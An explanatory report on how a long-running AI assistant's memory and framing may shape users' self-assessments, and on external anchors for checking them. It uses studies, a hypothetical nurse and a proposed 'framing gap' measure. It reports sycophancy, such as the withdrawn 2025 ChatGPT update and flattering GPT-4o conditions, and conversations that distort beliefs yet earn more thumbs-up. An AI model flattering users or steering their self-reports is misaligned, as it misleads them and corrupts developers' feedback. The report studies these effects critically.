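# External anchors for users' self-assessments during long-term use of an AI assistant

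## Why a long-running assistant complicates users' self-reports

Many people now use the same AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for months and bring it their work problems, health worries, plans and bad days. To find out whether the assistant helps, developers and researchers mostly ask users whether an answer was useful, how they are feeling, or whether they are getting better at a task.

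Most of these questions call for a self-assessment, a person's own judgment of their state, traits, abilities, progress or goals. A self-report is that judgment expressed as an answer, such as a rating from 0 to 10 or a written statement.

Someone who has discussed their life with one assistant for half a year may start to describe it in the assistant's terms. If they then report that they are doing better, the assistant has influenced the evidence about its own effects. One remedy is to compare the report with an external anchor, meaning a record or measure that the assistant did not shape. Examples include a diary entry from before the first conversation, or a colleague's opinion that did not come from the assistant.

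### Who relies on the answers

Developers use people's judgments to train a model and then to evaluate it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual training signals: ratings of conversations, choices between two candidate answers, and other measures of immediate satisfaction. Training pushes the model toward the kind of answer that people rated highly. This method assumes that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. The paper calls neglecting the difference "alignment myopia".

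Strictly speaking, a thumbs-up rates the answer, but a user who says "that helped" is also making a claim about their own state. With personal advice, the two judgments are hard to separate.

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT too agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal. In its August post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI promised better measures of long-term usefulness. The company wrote that it cares whether users leave having done what they came for, and that it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

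People often return to an assistant, and pay for it, because they believe it helps them. Return visits therefore often depend on users' self-assessments, even though they look like harder evidence than ratings because they record what people do. The August post also shows a new pop-up that suggests a break during long sessions. Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so the apparent way to stop is to give a favourable report.

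In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days and fill in a survey after each session. Some participants used a model with a memory of earlier sessions, some used one with a profile from an intake survey, and the rest used one with neither. Participants' ratings of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Since five days of use moved these ratings, six months of use may also affect them. Besides the surveys, the researchers used software to detect personal disclosures in participants' messages and a task to test whether people would accept impossible suggestions from the model.

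*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence: repeated endorsement, which is a behaviour; more frequent advice-seeking, which is a change in use; and lower satisfaction with human relationships, which is a reported outcome. It argues that each can inform the others but not replace them.

Users' self-assessments matter most to the users themselves, who often have little else to go on when they decide whether to keep the assistant, follow its advice, see a doctor or change jobs. There is also no obvious substitute for asking them. For example, payroll records can show how many shifts a nurse has worked, but only the nurse can report how it feels to face the next one.

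### What makes an assistant long-running

A long-running assistant uses its stored memory of the user to summarise the user's life repeatedly over months of conversations. This gives it more scope to affect how users see themselves over that period than a chat program that starts every conversation with no memory of them.

ChatGPT now works this way. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, describes a background process that reviews many past chats and synthesises what the system should carry forward, with "multi-year time horizons" in view, without the user having to ask. Once a trip is over, for example, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* explains that users can view and correct the result on a summary page, under headings such as work, hobbies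 and travel.

Summarizing a user's answers requires choosing how to word them. In the five-day trial, a second model turned participants' intake answers into short personal profiles for the assistant to use, and it described a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale as "often stays on task". That description is fair, but "sometimes loses focus" might have been fair too, and it could have led the assistant to steer the conversation differently.

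In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor at the University of Melbourne, describes a year-end review he received from ChatGPT. It covered 909 conversations and picked out three themes: the AI tools he was making for family doctors, his teaching and writing on planetary health, and his creative activities with his family. He found the portrait accurate, but it bothered him that he had accepted it without question, as if it were a considered verdict, when he had done none of the thinking that usually leads to one.

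*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) acknowledges that stored memory, in moderation, can help people remember commitments and track progress. It also proposes, explicitly as a hypothesis, that people who keep asking an AI "what usually works for me" may come to see themselves as less able to manage without it.

### Framing without falsehood

An assistant can affect users' self-reports through framing, even if everything it says is true. Framing is the choice of terms, comparisons and emphasis used to present true information. It affects salience, which is how readily a fact or memory comes to mind when a person makes a judgment. Hardly anyone reviews half a year of their life before answering a survey question. People answer from what comes to mind, which is likely to include whatever they have been talking about.

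In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) observes that phones count steps fairly well, so step counts come to stand for fitness. A photo app sets a family's Christmas pictures to sentimental music and may leave out the angry faces. The pictures are all genuine, but the resulting film suggests a loving family, which may be wrong. A chatbot can go further than these older technologies because it replies. In Osler's example, someone tells Claude about an awkward conversation at work and Claude tells them they were brave, an evaluation they might not have reached alone.

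Selection of this kind can help people. Osler also discusses the idea that a mood tracker could remind a depressed person that earlier low periods passed. But results with such devices have been mixed. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, notes that self-tracking was supposed to reveal people's "true self" but often produced anxiety and self-criticism.

Checking the facts can expose a lie, but it can miss a misleading framing in which every sentence is true. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models rules out both outright falsehoods and false impressions created through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It still allows Claude to choose what to emphasize, as in its example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time, and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily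 say that nothing could have been done, but it could point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have then, and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

Any reply from an assistant mentions some facts and omits others. Choosing them kindly and truthfully seems right as a standard of honesty, but it leaves the measurement problem mostly unsolved, because the choice can still affect what the user says next month when a survey asks how they are doing.

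Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant, is a separate fault. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that training on human feedback can encourage it. Osler worries that a flattering chatbot gives people the illusion that somebody else has confirmed their story about themselves, when a sister might have doubted it. But an assistant without sycophancy could still frame a user's self-report, through praise that the facts fully support or an accurate reminder of a terrible night.

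### The nurse

Suppose a hospital nurse starts using an assistant in January because she wants to deal better with stress at work and decide whether to retrain for a different job. She talks to it after most shifts. By the end of June she has described eighty shifts, forty that she handled well and forty that exhausted her.

Two versions of the assistant could respond differently when the user is low or undecided. One brings up shifts she handled well, such as the night she calmed a frightened patient or the time she caught a wrong dose. The other brings up shifts that exhausted her, such as the double shift in February or the evening she cried in the car park. Both versions mention only events that happened and that she reported herself.

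At the end of June, she rates "how I am coping" from 0 to 10 in a survey. Suppose that after six months she would answer 7 if she had used the good-shift version and 4 if she had used the hard-shift version.

She would sincerely write 7 in any of three cases. The reminders may have steadied her, so that she sleeps better and goes to work with less dread, in which case the assistant has helped. She may instead be as worn out as she would have been without the reminders, but remember the good nights first when she looks for evidence about herself. Or what she means by "coping" may have changed. In January it included having some energy left for her children, and by June it means getting through a shift competently.

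The 4 is no easier to interpret. Going over the bad shifts may have dragged her down, or she may now see clearly that the job is wearing her out, and will retrain in the autumn and be glad she did. A developer comparing the two scores would probably prefer the good-shift version, but the hard-shift version may have served her better if the job is doing her lasting harm.

An even mixture of good and bad shifts would probably be an improvement, but it is still a framing, because someone has to decide what "even" means. It could mean equal numbers of shifts, equal attention to each, or more weight for recent ones. Someone also has to decide whether one night of crying in a car park balances one well-run ward round.

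Her memory was selective before she opened the app, and her friends and her manager have their own favourite stories about her, so there is no untouched self-assessment to recover. But nobody uses her rating of how she is coping to evaluate her friends. The survey uses it to evaluate the assistant, which has been selecting her memories for six months.

### How the check becomes circular

If the developer records the nurse's 7 as a success and trains on scores like it, the next model will bring up good shifts more often. Scores will rise as more nurses answer 7, but the developer still won't know whether nurses are coping any better, because all its evidence comes from the conversations.

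Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had chosen to rate, looking for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words with bad results, apparently because many of them said they regretted doing so. The ratings therefore reflected harm only when users had noticed it.

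These results have limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were also rare in ordinary use. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Other evidence suggests that self-assessments are not completely malleable. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found no clear sign that a flattering assistant made people rate themselves above the average person.

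The nurse's case is harder in one respect than the cases of false belief. An outsider who suspects that a user has adopted a conspiracy theory can check the facts. The nurse already has her facts right, so an outsider needs something else to compare her 7 with.

### Six safeguards

Each of the following draws on something other than the assistant's own selection, or gives the user a way to change that selection.

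- A baseline is a self-rating or description that the user records before extended use, such as the nurse's account of how she was coping in the week before her first conversation.
- Early goals and commitments are the user's own written statements, also from before extended use, of what they want and what would count as getting it.
- An unassisted rating is a self-rating that the user makes without the assistant asking, wording, summarising or seeing the answer.
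- Behavioural and performance measures track what the user does, for example the nurse's sick days, hours of sleep or medication errors.
- Other people's judgments come from those who see the user outside the conversations, such as a ward manager or a partner.
- An editable memory log lets the user read, correct and delete the stored entries about them that the assistant carries from one conversation to the next.

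## What studies show about assistants changing how people see themselves

External anchors are worth using only if assistants change what people report about themselves. Experiments lasting from a few minutes to several weeks suggest that some self-reports change and others don't. Testing the nurse's case would require giving comparable people different selections of true details from their own lives for half a year, which none of these experiments did.

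### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether people come to rate their own personality more like a chatbot's after talking to it. Ninety-two American adults rated themselves on twenty traits with sliders from 0 to 100, chatted by text with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then rated themselves again on the same scale. Half, chosen at random, picked from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half had impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

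GPT-4o also filled in the scale, 100 times, and the researchers averaged its answers into a profile. For each participant, they added up the gaps between the person's ratings and the model's across all twenty traits, counting the full length of a slider as 1. In the personal-topic group, the average total fell from 4.19 before the conversation to 3.83 after it, or from about 21% to about 19% of the slider's length per trait. In the other group, the total fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant.

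A keyword search found that only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of these traits. Li and colleagues think people picked up the model's character from the way it wrote, much as friends come to see themselves as more alike. Participants who had longer conversations showed larger shifts, but they chose when to stop, so length may not have been the cause.

At the end, 33 of the 46 participants in the personal-topic group (72%) said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. This suggests that users can't be relied on to say whether an assistant has influenced their answers, although some of the 33 may not have changed at all, and few people would notice a shift of two points on a slider.

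### Could answering twice explain the shift?

Participants moved each slider by almost 8 points on average between the two questionnaires, but the net movement toward the model, across both groups, was just over 1 point. With ratings this noisy, the shift might have nothing to do with the conversation.

Regression to the mean seems unlikely to explain the shift toward the model's profile. Someone who happens to give an unusually extreme answer the first time will probably give a more typical one the second time, which can look like change when researchers select people for their extreme scores. Li and colleagues did not select people this way. In an unselected group, people who started unusually far from the model's profile would tend to move closer and people who started unusually near would tend to move away, so the average would stay about the same. Regression to the mean would also make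 the people who started furthest away shift the most, but the researchers found no significant relationship between starting distance and the size of the shift.

Repeated testing is harder to dismiss as an explanation. People may answer more steadily once they have seen the questions, which would bring their ratings closer to any sensible profile, including the model's, and closer to each other's. Li and colleagues did find that self-ratings in the personal-topic group became more alike, which they attribute to the shared influence of the model.

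Repeated testing may account for part of the shift but probably not all of it. The researchers point out that the impersonal-topic group answered the same questions twice without a significant shift. This is only partly convincing, because that group did move in the same direction, by a little under half as much, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. But the researchers also compared the two shifts directly, and the difference was significant (p = 0.026). Subtracting the impersonal-topic group's shift leaves about one point per trait.

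Even that point may not come from the model's personality. The two groups discussed different topics, and no participants spent the nine minutes writing about the personal topics on their own or discussing them with a model that had a different personality. Thinking about one's own life might change self-ratings by itself. If GPT-4o rates itself as cheerful and kind, people whose self-ratings moved toward the model's may just have felt a bit better about themselves after a pleasant chat.

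### Three weeks of agreement

Flattery seems the most obvious way for an assistant to inflate a user's self-assessment. The main experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI were to have twelve conversations over three weeks, choosing from topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic version was instructed to support the user's views. For the neutral version, a second pass removed validating language from the replies.

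People who used the sycophantic version reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation). They didn't report spending less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and the researchers' analysis links the lower satisfaction to that comparison. Their friends may have been just as good company as before, but seemed less so next to a very agreeable AI.

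The same flattery did not reliably raise people's opinion of themselves. Participants compared themselves with the average person before and after the three weeks, and the sycophantic group ended up only slightly above the neutral one (d = 0.06, p = 0.26). This null result deserves at least as much weight as the drop in satisfaction, because the researchers had named self-enhancement in advance as a primary outcome, while social satisfaction was exploratory. The sample was also large enough to make an effect of 0.2 or more on self-enhancement unlikely. There was a weak hint of inflation when participants compared themselves with specific people they knew, but it was not statistically significant (d = 0.11, p = 0.08).

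Neither result transfers easily to an assistant with memory. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the model could not learn about the user over time or mention successes from earlier conversations. They also instructed it to support people's views and decisions, which is different from telling people they are unusually capable.

Narrower judgments seem easier to change. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports single-session experiments on interpersonal conflicts. People who read a sycophantic reply to a written scenario rated themselves as more in the right than those who read a non-sycophantic one. The effect was about half as large when people discussed a conflict of their own in a live conversation. An agreeable assistant can apparently change someone's view of a particular quarrel without persuading them that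 they are better than most people. The nurse's rating of how she is coping lies somewhere between those two kinds of judgment.

A second null result comes from users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) compared 1,284 users' answers at the start and after four weeks. Grandiose self-perception barely changed, from 2.19 to 2.18 on a four-point scale. Life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. These figures have no comparison group, and regression to the mean is a serious possibility because people tend to download a mental-health app when they are feeling worse than usual.

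### A month with warm and cold models

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from its internal activity. Adding it made the model warm, chatty and apparently interested in a relationship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths, a topic (emotional matters or British politics), and a model that either could or could not use their earlier chats. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

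The warm versions mostly changed how people saw the AI. On scales from 0 to 100, they moved people 14 points from seeing their AI as a tool toward seeing it as a friend, compared with the cold versions. They also made AI seem 11 points more conscious and left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Participants with warm versions became more interested in future AI companionship, an effect that did not appear a month after a single conversation. As the novelty wore off, the difference in how engaging people found the warm and cold versions shrank from 11 points at the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

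Kirk and colleagues wanted evidence that did not depend on self-reports, so they let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to their AI. About 44% did. These participants had also reported more distress about parting, which suggests that the distress ratings had some validity. But on average, users of warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of cold ones, because many users of the coldest version also wanted to.

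Participants' reports about their own lives barely changed. After the month, questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties showed no detectable difference between people who used warm models and those who used cold ones. People who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Giving the model access to earlier chats made no difference to these scores, although participants could easily tell whether their model had it.

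The experiment offers some reassurance that a month of daily conversation doesn't automatically change what people say about themselves, but it varied how friendly the model was, not which facts about the user it brought up. The questionnaires asked about symptoms and relationships, and answers about progress or ability might be easier to influence.

### Borrowed words and rewritten stories

The most direct support for the worry that users will adopt an assistant's terms comes from a very small study. *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models* (Fan and Liu, 2025) followed sixteen adults in China with mild to moderate emotional distress, who talked with Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, twice a week for four weeks. The overlap between their words and the bot's rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth. Some also used the new wording outside the chats, including one who wrote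 in a diary that they now phrased their problems "in a more solution-focused way".

Scores on a questionnaire about finding meaning in difficult experiences rose too, from 23.8 to 28.4. The participants may have understood their lives better, or learned a vocabulary that raises scores on such questionnaires. Fan and Liu raise the same question, but they can't answer it with sixteen volunteers and no control group. Even the overlap in words is ambiguous, since any two parties who keep discussing the same troubles tend to share more words.

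In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person using cognitive reframing, a therapeutic technique that replaces self-defeating interpretations with more constructive ones. This is close to the framing the nurse would encounter, because the aim is to keep the events and change their meaning.

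Most participants felt better after reading the new version of their account. On five-point scales, negative emotion fell by an average of 0.61, but their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93. Their sense that it matched their current self also fell, by 1.29, while their sense that it matched the person they wanted to be rose by 0.61. No comparison group just reread their original account, so some of the relief may have come from writing it.

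The loss of ownership could protect people, since those who feel that a description isn't theirs may be slower to repeat it as their own. That protection might not last. One participant said that the first-person wording made the suggestions feel as though they were "really coming from me". The study lasted a single session, so it's unknown whether the others would have come to feel the same after many rewritten stories.

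### People who push back

Yang and colleagues asked participants to edit the AI's text and talk through their changes. Participants softened some of the AI's more confident sentences and deleted others. One balked at a line about committing to embrace their identity because they couldn't say it aloud with any confidence. Another complained that the AI had given her story a happy ending and lost "all the jagged parts" she wanted to keep. Some of Fan and Liu's participants were also unconvinced, and still found Ernie Bot's sympathy formulaic after a month.

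*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) describes people comparing their self-ratings with a personality profile that an AI inferred from traces of their behaviour at work. One participant decided that the AI was right and that they talked more than they had thought. Another agreed that they were humorous but rejected the word "teasing". In 99 of 411 comparisons (24%), people looked for a middle ground between their own rating and the AI's. Compromising is a partial form of resistance, but if the AI's rating is wrong, it still moves the person's self-assessment in the wrong direction.

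Some people go further and prefer the AI's account to their own. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants looked at charts of their values, some based on their survey answers and some that a language model had filled in from their chats. One participant thought the model's chart was better than the one from their survey. Others saw only a "general persona", and the model was especially likely to misread how much people cared about their public image or about power.

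In all these comparisons, people saw the AI's version on the screen, and the researchers invited them to judge it. But the nurse gets true reminders one at a time, during conversations about other things, and has no particular reason to object to any of them.

### Approval in real conversations

Records of ordinary use suggest that people often ask for an AI's verdict and seldom dispute it. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to sort 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that should reflect their own values. For example, asking the AI "tell me if I'm a good person" counts as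 moderate if the user regularly relies on it for such judgments. The models then summarised and grouped the conversations so that researchers could see patterns without reading anyone's chats.

The researchers checked the larger model's ratings against human ones, and over 95% were within one level. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The rates are therefore rough. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% in software development.

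Users' beliefs about their own identity and abilities were at risk, although beliefs about what other people were thinking came up more often. The AI seldom invented facts and more often enthusiastically confirmed what the user already believed.

Users probably gave these conversations more thumbs-ups than average partly because they had asked for confirmation, a verdict or a ready-made message and got it. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may like to defer. The data can't confirm either explanation, partly because, as Anthropic points out in its summary of the research, people who rate conversations may not be typical users and tend to rate ones that stand out.

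Higher approval does not necessarily make the next model worse. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores candidate replies during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Training with it would probably have little effect on how often a model gives such replies.

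The method covers only single conversations, so it cannot track a user over several months. It would probably classify the nurse's assistant as harmless, because each reminder is accurate and she makes her own decisions.

### From weeks to months

These studies show that conversations with an AI can shift some self-reports in the short term, and that people don't always notice. The idea that months of selective framing add up to a larger change is an inference.

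Some evidence suggests that these effects may grow with continued use. In Fan and Liu's four-week study, the overlap in words increased over time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious after a month of conversations, but not after a single conversation. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants told the chatbot more about themselves as the sessions went on, which would give an assistant with memory more true material to select from.

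But effects can also level off or fade. If every personal conversation moved people toward GPT-4o as far as the one in the experiment by Li and colleagues did, the average participant's self-ratings would match the model's after a dozen conversations. If each conversation instead closed the same fraction of the remaining gap, thirty would close more than nine-tenths of it. Many people have had far more conversations than that with ChatGPT, and it's hard to believe that they all now describe themselves as GPT-4o would. In the month-long trial, people formed their sense of the AI as a tool or a friend within the first week, and it then stayed about the same.

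Few studies last longer than a month, and those that do address different questions. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) is a six-week randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish. Participants' sense of belonging and of closeness to their university rose in the group using the app and stayed fairly flat in the control group. This is good evidence that the app changed people's answers, but it can't show whether their university lives improved or whether they had learned to describe them more warmly.

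*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 362 days later. Sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. But nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, which the study could correct for only statistically, and people already withdrawing from others may be more likely to turn to an AI companion. Neither of these longer studies varied how an AI presented users' own lives to them, so neither can measure a framing gap, the difference in average self-reports between comparable people given different framings of the same facts.

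## What it means for a self-assessment to be independent

A self-report is independent of framing if the person would have given the same answer under a different, equally accurate framing of the same facts. The nurse's report is not independent, because she answered 7 with the good-shift version but would have answered 4 with the hard-shift version. If she would have answered 6 with either version, her report would be independent, however often she had talked to the assistant.

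This definition is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened under different circumstances. Research on how AI systems change people's preferences already uses similar comparisons. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how to estimate how a user's preferences would have shifted if a different recommendation algorithm had served them from the start. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how far and how fast an AI system may move people's preferences, compared with where a baseline system would have taken them. They leave the choice of baseline open, so it could be a system that intervenes as little as possible or, in education, a human tutor. The definition above uses another framing of the same facts as its baseline, rather than life without an assistant.

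### When two framings are equally accurate

Both versions of the nurse's assistant mention only events that happened, but people can also learn from what a speaker chooses to mention. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that two logically equivalent descriptions may still convey different information. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of ground beef, which people rate more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". The usual explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations, but shoppers may also reasonably infer that a seller who mentions leanness has unusually lean beef.

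The nurse could reason in the same way. The assistant has a record of all eighty shifts, so if it keeps mentioning good ones, she may conclude that most went well, when only half did. Two framings are therefore equally accurate only if neither misleads the user about what it leaves out. The good-shift framing meets this condition if she knows the assistant picks good shifts to cheer her up, but not if she takes them as typical.

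The nurse's answer can depend on the framing without her being irrational. Fisher argues that many apparent framing effects are not irrational, because people may not realise that two descriptions amount to the same thing. But if she would have drawn a different conclusion from a different selection, her rating still isn't an independent check on the assistant.

### The framing gap

No nurse can live through the same six months twice, so researchers can randomly assign many nurses to the two versions and compare their average ratings. The difference between the averages is the framing gap.

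Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what such a comparison can show about yes-or-no choices. In their model, each person has a potential answer under each frame and is consistent if the two match, but researchers see only one of them. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse. If the opt-out policy never makes anyone less willing, then 40% would agree under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and the other 25% go along with the default. The comparison shows how many people the frame affects, but it can't identify all of them.

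If a frame pushes people in different directions, the average can hide its effects. If cheerful reminders raised half the nurses' ratings by a point and irritated the other half into lowering theirs by a point, the framing gap would be zero, although no nurse's report would be independent. The gap also misses the effects of anything the two framings share. If both versions constantly use the word "resilience", nurses in both groups may start judging themselves by it, and comparing the groups won't reveal that.

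### Measuring protection

An external anchor protects a self-report to the extent that it shrinks the framing gap:

protection = 1 − (framing gap with the anchor ÷ framing gap without it)

In a hypothetical result, nurses who only answer the June survey average 6.4 with the good-shift version and 5.6 with the hard-shift version, a gap of 0.8 points. Other nurses, also randomly assigned to the two versions, first reread what they wrote in January about how they were coping. They average 6.1 and 5.8, a gap of 0.3. The protection from rereading is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or 62.5%.

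A score of 0% means that the anchor made no difference to the gap, and 100% means that the gap disappeared. The score is negative if the gap widens. This could happen if nurses who have spent six months hearing about good shifts notice everything in the January description that has improved, while nurses who have heard about bad shifts notice everything that has got worse. The formula uses the size of each gap, not its direction, because otherwise an anchor that reversed the gap would score more than 100%.

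Protection means little when the original gap is tiny. A fall from 0.1 to 0.05 would count as 50% protection but could easily be due to chance. A useless anchor can also score perfectly. If it led every nurse to write 5, the gap would disappear, but the ratings would no longer contain any information.

### Accuracy, stability and influence

An independent report can still be wrong. Suppose another nurse is convinced that she is bad at calming frightened patients and would rate herself 3 whichever version she used, although patients settle faster with her than with anyone else on the ward. Goldin and Reck treat a consistent choice as a sign of what the person really prefers, but they acknowledge that this fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. A report can also be accurate without being independent. A gloomy nurse might rate herself accurately only because she got the version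 that emphasized her good shifts.

Independent reports can also change over time. If a nurse's father dies in April, she might answer 7 in March and 3 in May under either framing. Another nurse might answer 6 every month, but her answers depend on the framing if they stay steady only because regular reminders of good shifts keep her from noticing that she is slowly wearing out.

Independence also doesn't require that the assistant had no influence. Suppose both versions advise the nurse to hang blackout curtains for sleeping after night shifts. She sleeps better and answers 7 under either version, but would have answered 5 without an assistant. The assistant has raised her rating by two points, but its framing has not affected the rating. The reason for comparing two framings is that a comparison with no assistant would treat good advice as interference. Kanwal and Tran consider it implausible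 that AI systems could avoid influencing people's preferences altogether, and cite evidence that even asking people what they want can affect the answer.

### Five routes from framing to report

An assistant's framing can reach the nurse's June rating in five ways:

1. Her state really changes, because the reminders steady her.
2. Her standards or priorities change. She is as tired as before but expects less of herself, so she now describes the same sort of evening as coping.
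3. Her memory of the past changes. She comes to remember January as worse than it was, so June looks like progress.
4. Different facts come to mind when she answers, starting with the good shifts.
5. She answers to suit whoever asks. She privately thinks 5 but writes 7, because the assistant has been so encouraging and she doesn't want to seem ungrateful.

A user's self-assessment should change when her state changes, but it can also change because of her standards, her memory, what is on her mind or a wish to be polite, even when she feels and functions exactly as before.

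People often reconstruct the past instead of recalling it. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a theory in which people start from their current state and adjust for how much they believe they have probably changed. If someone expects a course to improve a skill and the skill stays the same, they will conclude that they must have been worse before. An assistant that keeps mentioning the nurse's progress gives her such a belief. That belief would probably affect her answer to "Are you coping better than in January?" more than her answer to "How did you cope today?"

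Several of these effects can occur together and may shift a rating in opposite directions. If the hard-shift version keeps reminding the nurse of her night in the car park, bad shifts will come to mind easily, which should lower her rating. But an ordinary tired evening may also seem mild compared with that night, which should raise it.

### How standards and priorities change

People's answers to a question about themselves can change because their standards, priorities or understanding of the question have changed, without a matching change in their state. Health researchers have studied this for decades and call it response shift. The term goes back to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme had done them good. The researchers suspected that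 participants now judged themselves by a stricter standard. They proposed adding a then-test, in which people look back and rate how they were at an earlier time.

Response shift comes in three kinds, which Vanier and colleagues prefer to call causes of it:

- Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard. A patient rates chronic back pain as 5 out of 10, then has an attack of renal colic, which is excruciating, and afterwards rates the same back pain as 3.
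- Reprioritisation is a change in how much the parts of a judgment matter. After a car crash that leaves lasting disability, good relationships may count for more in someone's quality of life, and physical functioning for less.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. After a period of depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health when they previously thought of it as physical. The nurse does something similar if "coping" no longer includes having energy left for her children.

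Conversation may be especially likely to produce such changes. *Response shifts in mental health interventions* (2013) reanalysed an influential trial of treatments for depression, using patients' answers to the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. After treatment, patients overstated their symptoms relative to their earlier answers, apparently because they had become better at assessing them. These changes were more apparent in patients who had received psychotherapy than in those who had taken medication, which makes sense because therapists try to change how patients see themselves.

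An assistant that discusses the nurse's work with her for six months is more like the therapist than the pill. But in this trial the response shift hid part of the patients' improvement, whereas people usually worry that an assistant will exaggerate improvement. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* (Bulteau, Sauvaget et al., 2019) reports that the trial analysis covered 155 patients, and cites a study of 320 adolescents in which the scores were off in the opposite direction. Because the direction varies, nobody could correct the nurse's rating by subtracting a standard amount.

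The effect may also be small. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues note in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* that earlier studies of therapy and response shift had no control groups. They reanalysed four trials that did, covering therapies for insomnia, for depressive symptoms in people with diabetes, and for cancer survivors seeking a sense of meaning. They expected response shift only among people who had received therapy. They found signs of it in all the treatment groups, but also in some of the control groups, where it was weaker or ran in the opposite direction. Accounting for it barely changed the trials' results. The therapies lasted only five to eight sessions, so these results don't show what six months of conversation would do.

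Response shift is also hard to tell apart from other influences. If someone's answers don't match their state, their standards may have changed, but they may also have misremembered the past or wanted to please the researcher. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven methods for studying response shift and found none that was best overall.

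### Which facts come to mind

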